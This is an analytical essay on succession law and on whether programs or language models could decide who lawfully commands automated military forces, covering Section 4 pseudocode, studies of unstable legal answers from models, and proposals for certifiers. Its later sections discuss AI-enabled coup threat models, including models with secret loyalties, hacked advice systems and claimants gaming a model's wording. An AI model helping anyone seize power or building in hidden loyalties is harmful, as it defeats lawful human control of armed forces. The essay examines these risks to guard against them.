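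The council itself may have been divided. Mohseni-Ejei said publicly that "heavy strikes" would continue on targets in countries that had let others use their territory against Iran, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Iran hardliners lash out at Pezeshkian over Gulf apology*. His statement literally fits the exception, but its emphasis was the opposite of Pezeshkian's. A member of parliament denied that the forces had ever fired at will and asked the council's other two members to say openly whether they endorsed what the president had announced in its name, according to Business Today's *‘Weak, unacceptable’*. He was a hostile critic, but a unit commander would have needed the same information, because one member of a three-man council cannot command alone.

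The clerics named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as leader about a week after the strike. This gave the forces a single commander again, but he disappeared from view. Hafezi and McDowall (2026), in *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, reported in July that he had not sent even a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures as making the decisions, and found it unclear what power he had. Outsiders had to rely on other people's accounts of his orders. On 9 November, for example, Pezeshkian said that the leader had instructed officials to end the state of "neither war nor peace", according to *Leader ordered Iran’s officials to end state of ‘neither war nor peace’* (2026) from Press TV, a state outlet.

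### Missing facts, missing law and late courts

Better sensors and records would help with some of these failures but not others. Perimeter's designers needed to know whether anyone in the Soviet leadership was alive, and Iran's council needed to know which units had received its order. A more robust communications network would have improved both situations, although Iran's council would still have been divided.

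In South Korea, the vote was public and nobody disputed the count of 192, but the constitution did not specify how many votes were required. Until the court settled the threshold, no amount of data could have established whether Han or Choi was in command. The court's delay did little damage because Han had given way, although nothing forced him to while the threshold was in dispute. North Korea's clause also leaves "danger" undefined, but a court is unlikely to define it, and certainly not in the minutes that the clause allows.

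Venezuela is harder to classify because its constitution had rules for both kinds of absence and its court ruled within hours. The process failed because the court refused to choose between the two, and the Assembly then stayed silent. A force that obeyed the ruling would have had a clear commander every day since 3 January, but it would also have helped her stay in power past every limit in the constitution.

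## Writing succession law as a computer program

Before a machine could follow succession law, someone would have to rewrite it as rules a computer can run. Computer scientists have done this with other statutes for more than 40 years, mostly those on citizenship, taxes and benefits, where an official can usually correct a wrong answer later. Their methods suit parts of succession law well and help identify which conditions would make a program halt.

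### Conditions and exceptions

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a lawyer. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the result, which ran in a version of Prolog, a programming language built on if-then rules. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. For example, a person is a British citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force and had a parent who was then a citizen or settled there. The program starts from the conclusion and searches for other rules that establish each condition. When it has no rule for a condition, it prompts the user for the answer. By December 1983 about 150 rules were running on a small computer, and the whole act would have needed about 500.

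Logicians call such a condition a predicate. The program must mark it true or false before the rule gives a result. The act didn't define some predicates, such as whether an applicant was of good character. Sergot and colleagues left these open and let the program give qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." That works in an immigration office because an official can decide whether Peter is of good character. But if an air-defence battery receives the answer "The vice president is in command, if the president is unable," it still has no basis for determining whose orders to follow.

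Statutes often state a general rule and then list exceptions. Sergot and colleagues handled most exceptions with "negation as failure", which means that the program treats an exception as absent once every attempt to prove it has failed. The method relies on the closed-world assumption that anything not known to be true is false. This assumption suits a president's powers fairly well, because he keeps them unless someone can show that a valid letter or declaration has transferred them. Ronald Reagan, for example, kept his powers during surgery in 1981 because no such document had transferred them. But the assumption is dangerous when the Speaker is missing, because the program would pass over her at once if it could not prove she was available. The programmer has to decide separately for each predicate what a lack of information means.

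The nationality program had the same difficulty with abandoned babies. Under the act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A program that assumed unknown parents were unqualified would have refused the child citizenship, the opposite of what Parliament intended. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program ask the user about the parents directly, and only once both had been identified. They also noticed that the child might have to lose its citizenship if the parents turned up later and neither qualified, which the act made no provision for. Congress's statute has a similar gap if rescuers find the Speaker alive after someone else has taken the oath.

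New Zealand, France and Germany have since backed programmes that model legislation as flowcharts or decision trees, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026). The trees grow very quickly when exceptions have their own exceptions, so keeping a large set of rules consistent takes a lot of manual checking.

### Events and conflicts

Military command can change much faster than citizenship, sometimes twice in an afternoon. In 1986 Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, who both worked on the nationality program, published the event calculus, a method for keeping track of such changes. The programmer lists the kinds of event that matter and what each one starts or ends. Whatever an event starts continues until another event ends it. To work out who held the president's powers at a given moment, the program finds the last event before then that gave them to someone and checks that nothing had ended the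 arrangement by that moment.

George W. Bush's medical procedure in 2002 fits this method easily. His first letter made Dick Cheney acting president, and his second letter ended Cheney's time in the role. Bush's waking up changed nothing because it was not an event under the rules. If a declaration sent at noon is entered at half past one, the program can correct its record of the past. But it cannot undo an order that a force has already carried out based on the earlier record. It also needs a time for each event, and nobody recorded the moment in January 2024 when Lloyd Austin became unable to do his job.

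Catala, a newer programming language, is designed mainly to handle exceptions. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko developed its wording with lawyers so that code can follow a statute paragraph by paragraph. The main example in their paper, *Catala* (2021), is an American tax rule. A person who sells a home can generally exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income, but a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples. The programmer writes both limits and marks the second as an exception, so that it overrides the first whenever it applies.

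If two exceptions apply at once and neither outranks the other, Catala stops with a conflict error. If no rule applies, it returns an empty result. Merigoux and colleagues consider a conflict a sign of either a programmer's mistake or "a fatal flaw in the law". They designed Catala for areas such as taxes and pensions, where the law defines its terms well and nobody expects much human judgement, and they do not claim that it suits all law.

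Even those areas are hard to code. According to Merigoux and colleagues, French military pay involves 174 bonuses and supplements, and the state scrapped a replacement payroll system after some military spouses had received a payment of three cents. They also found an error in the official program for French family benefits. They gave years no fixed length in Catala, so that programmers would have to specify one. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment is similarly unclear about how to count days. If a president sends his reply at 2 p.m. on Monday, the vice president and Cabinet might have until 2 p.m. on Friday to answer, or until midnight that night.

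### Section 4 and the line of succession in pseudocode

The rules below cover the main path through Section 4 and the first two steps of the statutory line of succession. They leave out inauguration day, displacement by someone higher in the line, a Congress that is not in session, and any early end to the waiting periods. Each new predicate has a number.

```
SECTION 4  (on the reading that the president must wait)

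The vice president acts as president from time T
   if   the vice president signed a declaration of inability      (1)
   and  the other signers are principal officers                  (2)
   and  they are a majority of all the principal officers         (3)
   and  they sent it to the two leaders in Congress at T          (4)

The president resumes his powers
   if   he sent a declaration that no inability exists            (5)
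   and  four days have passed since then                          (6)
   and  not [a second declaration met 1 to 4 in that time]

After a second declaration, the president resumes his powers
   if   Congress received that declaration                        (7)
   and  21 days have passed since then                            (8)
   and  not [two-thirds of each house found him unable]           (9)

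THE LINE OF SUCCESSION

The line opens
   if   the presidency is vacant                                 (10)
        or the president is unable                               (11)
   and  the vice presidency is vacant                            (12)
        or the vice president is unable                          (13)
   and  for any inability, [WHO?] has declared it                (14)

The Speaker acts as president
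   if   the line is open
   and  there is a Speaker                                       (15)
   and  she is constitutionally eligible                         (16)
   and  she has resigned as Speaker and from the House           (17)

The president pro tempore acts as president
   if   the line is open
   and  there is no Speaker, or she has failed to qualify        (18)
   and  if she is missing, [WHO?] has ended the wait             (19)
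   and  he meets 16 and has resigned his own posts

An acting president's powers end
   if   [WHO?] has declared the president or vice president
        able again                                               (20)
```

The 20 predicates fall into four kinds. A computable predicate, such as whether four days have passed or two-thirds of a house voted one way, needs only arithmetic. An attestable predicate concerns an event, such as the sending of a letter. A machine can rely on an attestation, a statement by a named official or body that the event happened, instead of verifying it independently. An evaluative predicate, such as whether the president is unable to carry out the duties of the office, needs somebody's judgement. A missing predicate depends on a decision that the law has not assigned to anyone.

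| Kind | Section 4 | Line of succession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | 3, 6, 8, 9 | None | 4 |
| Attestable | 1, 4, 5, 7 | 10, 12, 15, 16, 17 | 9 |
| Evaluative | 2 | 11, 13, 18 | 4 |
| Missing | None | 14, 19, 20 | 3 |

Another programmer might divide the conditions differently and get other totals. Some cases are also borderline. An official can usually attest to a Speaker's age and residence, but deciding whether she is a natural-born citizen could require a legal judgement.

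A program can apply Section 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment without judging whether the president is unable to serve, because it only has to verify that the required officials have declared it. This avoids the most important of the judgments that seem to be the main obstacle to writing succession law as a program. The only one left in Section 4 is who counts as a principal officer, which matters only when the signatures of acting secretaries could change the result.

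The three missing predicates block the program because each requires a judgement that Congress has not assigned to anyone. If the president and vice president are both in a coma, every doctor in the hospital may agree on predicates 11 and 13, but the program still stops at 14 because nobody has the authority to make the declaration. If both have been killed, predicate 14 doesn't apply, and the program goes on to the Speaker.

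Section 4 has no missing predicate, but the line at the top of the code hides a choice between two readings. On the other reading, the president resumes his powers as soon as he replies, so a programmer would delete predicate 6 and the test for a second declaration from the second rule. Given the same facts, the two versions could mark every predicate the same way and still name different people as commander.

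### One holder, no holder or a dispute

A program with a single field for the commander's name will tend to fill it in, whether or not the law supports a name. The output needs at least three possible values: one person holds the president's powers, nobody holds them, or the holder is in dispute.

| Situation | Output |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden has sent his letter and is under anaesthetic, 2021 | One holder: Kamala Harris |
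| Ronald Reagan is in surgery and nobody has sent anything, 1981 | One holder: Reagan, who cannot act |
| An attack has killed the president and vice president, and the Speaker has not yet resigned | No holder |
| A president has replied to a Section 4 declaration an hour ago | Disputed: the vice president or the president |
| 192 South Korean lawmakers have voted to impeach the acting president, and no court has ruled | Disputed: Choi Sang-mok or Han Duck-soo |

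Reagan's case shows why at least three values are needed. A force that needed a decision from him would also need data showing that the rightful holder was unconscious.

Catala's empty result and conflict error correspond closely to "no holder" and "disputed", but the conflict error ends the program. In a benefits office, a clerk can then look at the file, but a weapon whose succession program has crashed may keep following its last instructions. The program should therefore return a dispute as an ordinary result, with the names of the claimants and the reason for the doubt.

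The program can report a dispute over the law only if the programmer has included the losing interpretation as well as the winning one, so someone has to decide which weak arguments to include. If every argument qualifies, anyone with a bad legal theory, including an enemy, can cast doubt on who commands the whole force. If only convincing arguments qualify, the program could name the vice president and report no dispute while the president, backed by his own lawyers and some of the generals, was still issuing orders. It seems better to include an argument when officials are likely to act on it, even if it is probably wrong. But then the program's answer depends partly on how officials behave, which no statute can settle in advance.

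### Words and officials

H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why legal rules are subject to uncertainty about both words and officials. He used the term "open texture" to mean that legal words are clear in ordinary cases and unclear in unusual ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may or may not cover a bicycle. Similarly, "unable" covers a president in a coma and does not cover one with a cold, but people will disagree about a president who is awake, talkative and confused.

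More careful drafting can remove much of this uncertainty. An amendment could state that a president who replies must wait four days, and that acting secretaries count. A statute could provide that a Speaker has failed to qualify if the Clerk of the House certifies that nobody has been able to reach her for six hours. It could also name who declares a dual inability and its end. Predicates 14, 19 and 20 would then become attestable, and the program above would run in nearly every case its drafters had anticipated. Unforeseen cases would still arise, but there would be fewer of them.

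Every legal system needs some way to tell which rules are law. Hart argued that written texts alone cannot settle this, and that it ultimately depends on a shared practice among officials, which he called the rule of recognition. American judges, legislators and officers, for example, treat the Constitution, and statutes validly made under it, as law. Another clause declaring the Constitution valid would add nothing, because people would first have to accept that clause.

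Hart used a royal succession to show why law needs accepted rules as well as habits of obedience. In his example, everyone has habitually obeyed King Rex for years. When Rex dies and his son gives a first order, nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying the son, but the order is already law because officials accept a rule that gives him the right to succeed. Similarly, a military force has not yet formed a habit of obeying a new president a minute after noon on inauguration day, but the president's orders already have legal authority under an accepted rule.

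A serious fight over succession damages this shared practice because it divides the officials whose agreement makes the rule valid, including the president, the vice president, the Cabinet and the leaders of Congress. Suppose Congress passed a very detailed succession act and the losing side argued that it was unconstitutional, as Akhil and Vikram Amar argue about putting legislators in the line of succession. Neither more detail nor a clause declaring the act constitutional would answer an objection to Congress's power to make such a rule. The program could count the officials who supported each claimant, but someone would have to choose which officials counted and how many were enough, and the losing side could reject those choices too.

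Clear drafting is still useful because the two sides in most disputes share nearly all of the law. A president and vice president who disagreed about the four-day wait would both rely on the 25th Amendment, and one clearer sentence could have prevented the quarrel. In South Korea, Han objected to the vote against him but stepped aside, and the Constitutional Court's later ruling settled who held the powers. Drafting cannot cover the case in which one side also rejects the court or official meant to settle the dispute. Hart thought that when a court decides such a basic question, its authority to do so may become established only afterwards, once others have gone along with the decision. A machine that has to act before then has no way to determine whether others will go along with it.

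The strongest reply is that most successions are not like this. Since 1967 a vice president has taken over a president's powers five times: Gerald Ford in 1974, and for medical procedures in 1985, 2002, 2007 and 2021. Simple rules for Sections 1 and 3 of the amendment would have given the correct result every time, as long as they did not require Reagan's 1985 letter to cite Section 3. Ordinary inaugurations are even easier for such rules to handle.

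This is a good reason to write the program. An isolated unit could use it to find out what document to look for, and it would account for a secretary's resignation the week before. But most of the cases it handles well are ones that an officer with a working telephone could settle in a minute, so success in them would be poor evidence of how it would perform in a real dispute, where the most important thing is that it reports the dispute.

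### The same law in different hands

Programmers can turn even an undisputed law into different programs. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the same speed readings from an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* The programmers had to settle questions that legislators had never considered, such as whether 100 consecutive readings above the limit were 100 offences or one.

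Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the army's military academy, and had two weeks. Some were told to enforce the letter of the law, while others worked from a detailed specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. Since the groups had different instructions and no legal training, the spread in results probably exaggerates how far experts would disagree. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she agreed only if she could build in an exemption for herself.

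The researchers concluded that governments should be wary of letting outside contractors turn law into code, because small details of the code can require decisions by someone with rule-making authority. This concern is even stronger for succession law. An engineer at a drone company coding "shall resume" would be choosing between a president and a vice president, perhaps without knowing that the phrase's meaning was disputed. If the Navy and the Air Force bought their software from different companies, their drones might follow different commanders. Using a single program for every service would prevent that, but a programmer's mistake would then affect the whole force.

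A later article by Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), argued that automated systems should keep some human inefficiency, partly as a safeguard against perfect enforcement. The argument for delay is weaker for an air-defence battery than for a traffic court, but fairly good for any order that can wait an hour.

*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021), a study of Australian law, distinguishes "coding validation", which tests the code, from "legal alignment", which tests the legal interpretation. Both versions of the Section 4 program would pass any technical check, since each is consistent and always gives an answer. Only an argument about the amendment's text and history can show that one of them is probably wrong.

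### Language models as translators

Large language models have greatly reduced the work of translating law into code. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o turned 13 American states' laws on reporting data breaches into Python code, almost all of which compiled. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did best on tax cases when it translated both the statute and the facts itself, without a hand-made version to rely on. Graus's *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which evaluators judged 60 per cent of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be at least as good as manual ones.

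Code can run and still misstate the law. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records several model translations from January 2024 that looked plausible but got the rule wrong. In one, a check came out true whatever the facts were. Only well-chosen tests exposed the errors. The paper recommends that models propose code and people verify it against test cases, and it predicts that newer models will do better. That is sensible advice for tax law, but a test case needs a known right answer. Succession law has only five real transfers since 1967 to test against, and lawyers disagree about the right answer in the disputes that worry planners most.

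The most useful evidence comes from *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), which had nine models from different companies each turn ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. Another step matched conditions that meant the same thing in different trees. A solver, a program that searches combinations of true and false, then looked for every case in which two trees gave different results. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure disagreed slightly more often.

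Some of the disagreements came from plain mistakes. In a rule on unfair contract terms, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, required two conditions where either one was enough. Others reflected real disputes among lawyers. Eight of the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race for the police. Four treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, and the other four applied the exception only to lawfully acquired data. The European Commission and AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, disagree about the same clause. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes like Kimi's, but they would have no obvious way to settle a dispute that comes from the wording.

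Government lawyers could use this method on succession law at little expense, long before a crisis. They could have several models encode Section 4 and the 1947 act, use a solver to find cases where the versions give different results, and ask Congress to fix the wording responsible, such as an ambiguous "unless" or an undefined "fails to qualify".

Agreement among the models would be much weaker evidence. Vernie and Grabmair point out that comparing the versions cannot detect an error they all share. Their models also saw only the text of each provision, without the guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult. Most published scholarship holds that a president must wait four days, so models trained on it might well all encode that reading. A designer who saw nine matching programs could then conclude that the point was settled, even though a president trying to regain his powers would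 have every reason to dispute it.

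## Leaving the judgement to a language model

Anyone who turns succession law into code has to choose between interpretations of it in advance. The alternative is to leave the law in English and have a language model read it during the crisis, together with the day's letters, orders and news reports. The model would identify who is lawfully in command, much as a staff lawyer might.

### Machines loyal to the law

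The main attraction of using a language model is that it can weigh facts the drafters did not foresee. For example, Congress wrote no rule for a missing Speaker. Like a sensible lawyer, a model could consider how much of her building was still standing, whether rescuers had reached her floor, and whether any decision was urgent enough to justify passing over her. It could also recognise Ronald Reagan's 1985 letter as a transfer of power, even though he wrote in it that he did not think Section 3 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment applied.

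O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should serve the people they work for only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. They make the claim most firmly for government, where legal immunity often protects officials from being held to account afterwards. Models can already read statutes with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues think engineers no longer have to hard-code a few legal rules, as earlier scholars mostly assumed they would. They expect future agents to find the relevant law, keep up with changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

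Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, addresses a different risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who plot a coup have always needed soldiers, who may refuse to take part. A president with an army of obedient machines would not have that problem, and as commander-in-chief he could make a respectable argument that they should obey him. In one of the paper's scenarios, officials rush robots into service during a crisis after training them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. Forethought wants military systems to follow the law and control over them to be divided among several officials.

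Both proposals work well against a general with no claim to office. They help much less when a president and a vice president each have a legal argument, because a machine designed to follow the law still has to take orders from one of them.

The companies that build the models face the same limit. They write documents, often called model specs, that describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading companies were already instructing their agents to obey the law. In April of that year, Forethought wrote that existing rules did not address coups, because models were not yet capable enough to help much with one. It recommended adding rules against helping anyone to break the law or to build secret loyalties into other systems. A rule against helping anyone to seize power illegally is worth having, but in a contested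 succession each side will accuse the other of an illegal seizure.

### Whose reading of the law

Forethought asks what a system should do "in a constitutional crisis where different authorities disagree about what's legal", but leaves the question open.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two approaches. A model could rely on its own reasoning about the law, but it might act on a very unorthodox conclusion, and the law may sometimes have no right answer. Or the model could predict what a court would decide. Federal judges do something similar when they apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. They estimate how the state's highest court would rule. The prediction has to leave out improper influences. A judge must not consider whether the swing vote on the state court is easy to bribe, and a model should not factor in the chance of hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon.

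Predicting how a court would rule would have suited the dispute over Han Duck-soo's suspension, because everyone knew that South Korea's Constitutional Court could rule on it. The approach suits the United States badly because, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out, many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. Disputes under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment probably won't reach one either.

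Deferring to the executive's lawyers doesn't work either. The president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, but usually leaves this to the attorney general and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring law-following machines would intrude on that power. A succession dispute raises a more basic problem, because both claimants could issue an interpretation, and the model would have to determine which of them held the president's powers before it could determine whose interpretation to accept.

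Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with two colleagues, discussed these difficulties in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He suggested that a model could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the justices were acting in good faith. Without that condition, justices who joined a coup could use their rulings to put the automated forces on its side. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that good faith is hard to define. Davidson replied that models, like people, can work with vague terms. That may be true, but the condition also allows the model to disregard a real ruling, and the losing claimant will argue that the justices acted in bad faith.

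Filan also worried that machines could follow the law too faithfully. The United States exists because some British colonies broke away illegally, and he thought it healthy that parts of a country can sometimes do so. Davidson conceded that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. If California declared independence, he said, the design of an automated army would already determine whether it tried to stop the secession, even if nobody had meant to decide that. At present, a power struggle settles such questions. He wondered whether models should instead try to be wise in a constitutional crisis and weigh the interests of everyone involved. This seems a worse way to choose a commander than a mediocre rule, because nobody could tell beforehand whom the machines would obey.

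Designers also have to choose a method of interpretation. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a record of discussions among more than 40 scholars in Cambridge, asks whether a law-following AI should be a textualist, which goes by the words of a law, or a purposivist, which goes by its aim. In the case of the missing Speaker, a textualist could say that the House still has a Speaker, so the line of succession stops with her. A purposivist could say that Congress wanted somebody able to govern, and move on to the president pro tempore. American judges often disagree about method and work out their disagreements case by case, but a designer's choice would apply to every machine at once.

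### How steady the readings are

Language models have become much better at law. According to Lawfare, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal tasks. But good lawyers disagree about succession disputes, and models have done less well when tested on questions of that kind.

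In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) used 500 federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one. They had o1, an OpenAI model, condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, changing the names to make the case harder for a model to recognise. They then put each question to each of three models 20 times, in identical words and with the randomness setting at zero.

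| Model | Questions on which it gave both answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently the second time. The cause may be as trivial as the order in which a company's servers add up numbers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who decided a child custody case by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court.

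Low agreement with the court counts less against the model than it seems to, because one judge in three also disagreed with the court. The study also did not measure how consistently a human judge would rule if he heard the same appeal 20 times.

The wording of the question is another source of error. Some American judges look for a legal term's "ordinary meaning", and one of them, Kevin Newsom, asked language models what "landscaping" means in a dispute over insurance for a trampoline. He reasoned that models learn from so much everyday writing that their answers can show how people use words. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested that idea with 138 insurance scenarios, each in nine wordings. One wording was a "yes or no" question about whether the policyholder was covered, another reversed the options to "no or yes", and others had the model say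 whether it disagreed with a statement. They ran 14 models with publicly available weights, plus GPT-4, and compared the results with answers from 1,338 people in an earlier study.

Small changes in format could reverse a model's answer, and the best match with the human answers was only moderate. Purushothama and colleagues also describe earlier work by Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording. Other scholars, including Hoffman and Arbel, regard models as a valuable source on ordinary meaning.

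These results probably understate what a current model can do. Purushothama and colleagues took the first word of each reply as the answer, which left no room for reasoning. The three models in the table date from 2024. Even then, o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did better than GPT-4o, giving mixed answers on only 14 of the 50 appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tried it on. Neither study was about succession, where the documents are shorter than in most appeals but there are far fewer precedents.

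### Many copies, one mistake

Suppose that a thousand drones each carry a copy of the same model, and that, given a particular set of facts, the model names the vice president as commander 14 times out of 20. If each drone queries its own copy, about 700 will follow the vice president and 300 the president, although they all have the same software and information. Headquarters could instead query the model once and send the answer to every drone. That would prevent the split, but a wrong answer would misdirect the whole force.

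A model giving the same answer every time is poor evidence that the law is clear. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine-tenths of the appeals, though the judges had disagreed on every one. Headquarters could still ask the question many times and treat differing answers as a sign that the law is in doubt, which would catch some cases.

Using models from several companies is a more promising reply, though Forethought recommends it for a different reason. If somebody has secretly made one company's model loyal to himself, a rival's model is unlikely to share that loyalty. Davidson suggested that one company's system might control a robot while another's could shut it down. This seems a good defence against tampering.

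Checking language models against one another is a weaker defence against accidental misreading. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, any two of the three models agreed on 70 to 79 per cent of answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed most often. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about half the time. The published rates also imply that when these two agreed, they matched the court about 54 per cent of the time, no better than GPT-4o alone. The models may have learned from similar legal texts, or o1's summaries may have biased both of them the same way.

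It might be safer to ask a language model for the strongest arguments on each side than for a decision. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme relied on o1 to write such arguments, and thought it excellent at summarising cases. A model that can do this for an appeal can probably do it for a disputed succession. A force could then use the model to detect that there are serious arguments on both sides, without accepting its choice between them.

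### A claimant who shapes the news

In the interview, Davidson drew on *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book about military coups. Singh argues that most soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing them that the coup has already won. They take the radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and rely on the lack of open opposition to make the claim credible. A model that reads the news to find out who is in command would depend on the material that plotters most want to control.

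Reports that officials have accepted a new leader are hard to ignore, because a legal system ultimately depends on what its officials accept. But if the model treats those reports as evidence and the drones follow its answer, the drones' obedience becomes further evidence that the new leader is in charge, so a false report could become true within an hour. Forethought describes a related scenario in which plotters hack an advice system that most officers use, then use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support.

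A claimant might get the answer they want from the model without lying or hacking anything. A sitting president's staff would probably have access to the same model, so they could privately test hundreds of versions of a legal memorandum on it and publish the one that worked. Forethought warns that leaders could use AI to craft justifications of this kind. Purushothama and colleagues point out that an interested party could exploit the models' sensitivity to wording. Even "Is the president unable?" and "Has the vice president lawfully taken over?" might get answers that imply that different people are in charge.

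Officials are easy to mislead too, as the false report of James Brady's death showed in 1981. A model could compare many more reports than officials can, and might notice that an announcement came from only one source. Designers could also settle the wording of the question years beforehand, test it in many variants, and limit the model to documents with valid signatures.

Letting the model read only authenticated documents would defeat most forged news, but it would also exclude reports from the rescue workers looking for the Speaker, which will not carry an official signature. A model that ignores those reports is hardly better than the fixed program it was meant to improve on. A compromise would let the model read everything but accept only authenticated documents as grounds for recognising a new commander. Unsigned news could then raise doubt about who is in command but not settle the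 question. That doubt can still be enough for a plotter. Davidson thought that a coup could succeed with about 10 per cent of an automated force if the other 90 per cent did nothing whenever the constitutional position was unclear.

### A power that no law gives

The 25th Amendment gives the vice president, the Cabinet and Congress a part in deciding who holds the president's powers, but gives none to software or its supplier. If the whole automated force acted on a language model's answer about who holds those powers, that answer would in practice settle the dispute, and the losing claimant would have nowhere to appeal.

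One reply is that soldiers already make this judgement. If two people claim to be president, a colonel has to obey one of them or neither, even though no statute makes him the judge of their claims. The comparison is partly fair, but a model would decide for every unit at once, not just one regiment. It also cannot be put on trial, whereas a colonel may have to defend his choice at a court-martial.

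The people who prepared the model would also have made part of the decision years earlier, by choosing its training material, its method of interpretation and the wording of the question. The White House's June 2026 memorandum bars vendors from altering such a model without the government's approval, so the last people able to adjust it before a dispute would work for the sitting president, who is likely to be one of the claimants.

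In a more modest design, the model would advise an officer, who would make the choice. Lawfare describes systems that set out a legal argument as a graph, so a reader can follow each step and see which one the parties dispute. That would help an officer who had an hour to decide, but one with only five minutes would probably accept the model's conclusion. If every headquarters used the same model, its conclusion would then still determine the choice for most of the force.

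O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following machine reads a statute, which would magnify that judge's mistakes and expose the judge to great pressure. To keep the final word with people without relying on one judge, they would send disputes about the law governing such machines first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. Congress already requires three-judge panels for certain election cases because those cases need unusual public acceptance.

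A random panel would be hard for a claimant to pack, and its members would hold an office that the law recognises. But it could take days to assemble, and it might decline to hear a question about the presidency. It also could not settle the doubtful points in advance, because federal courts do not answer hypothetical questions.

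## Who certifies the successor, and what forces may do until then

Even the best panel of judges would have to be told whether the president was dead, and a drone is less able to find out for itself. No sensor can detect a death in a distant hospital or an inability that doctors still dispute. The drone has to accept an attestation, so whoever is authorized to sign one has much of the practical power to decide who commands.

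A certifier should have to attest to as little as possible. A clerk can reliably certify a plain fact such as "The Speaker's office received the declaration at 12:04." But a clerk who signed "The vice president is in command" would be interpreting Section 4, and so taking a side in the dispute over the four days. Signatories are most needed for the facts that the law names nobody to certify: a president's death, a dual inability, the end of a dual inability, and the moment to stop waiting for a missing Speaker.

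### The candidates

| Certifier | Independence from the claimants | Speed | Survival in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice president and Cabinet | Low: one of them gains the powers, and the president chose the rest | Minutes, if they agree | Poor when they are together in Washington |
| Congressional leaders | Mixed: they come from both parties, but two are in the line of succession | Hours | Poor when Congress is sitting |
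| A court | Fairly high, though presidents appoint the judges | Hours to months | Good if the judges live around the country |
| A medical panel | Fairly high | Days, if it must examine the president | Good, but it may be unable to reach the patient |
| Military officers | Low: they would be certifying their own commander | Minutes | Good |
| A mixed body | Higher than most of its members have alone | Hours, if members can sign remotely | Good if they live far apart |

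The drafters of the 25th Amendment chose the vice president and Cabinet partly for speed. In a 1965 report that Neale quotes, the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted "prompt action by the persons closest to the President". But people that close to a president may die with him, and the secretaries owe him their jobs. In 1988, a Miller Center commission expected Cabinet members to be "overly reluctant" to admit publicly that a president had any deficiencies. Scholars whom Neale cites also think that vice presidents are more often timid than power-hungry. The group therefore seems more likely to withhold a declaration it should sign than to sign a false one.

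Under Sections 3 and 4 of the Twenty-Fifth Amendment, the Speaker and the president pro tempore already receive the letters about a president's ability to serve, so they could confirm receipt without gaining any new power. But if the vice president could not serve either, they would be certifying their own succession, because the Speaker is next in line, followed by the president pro tempore.

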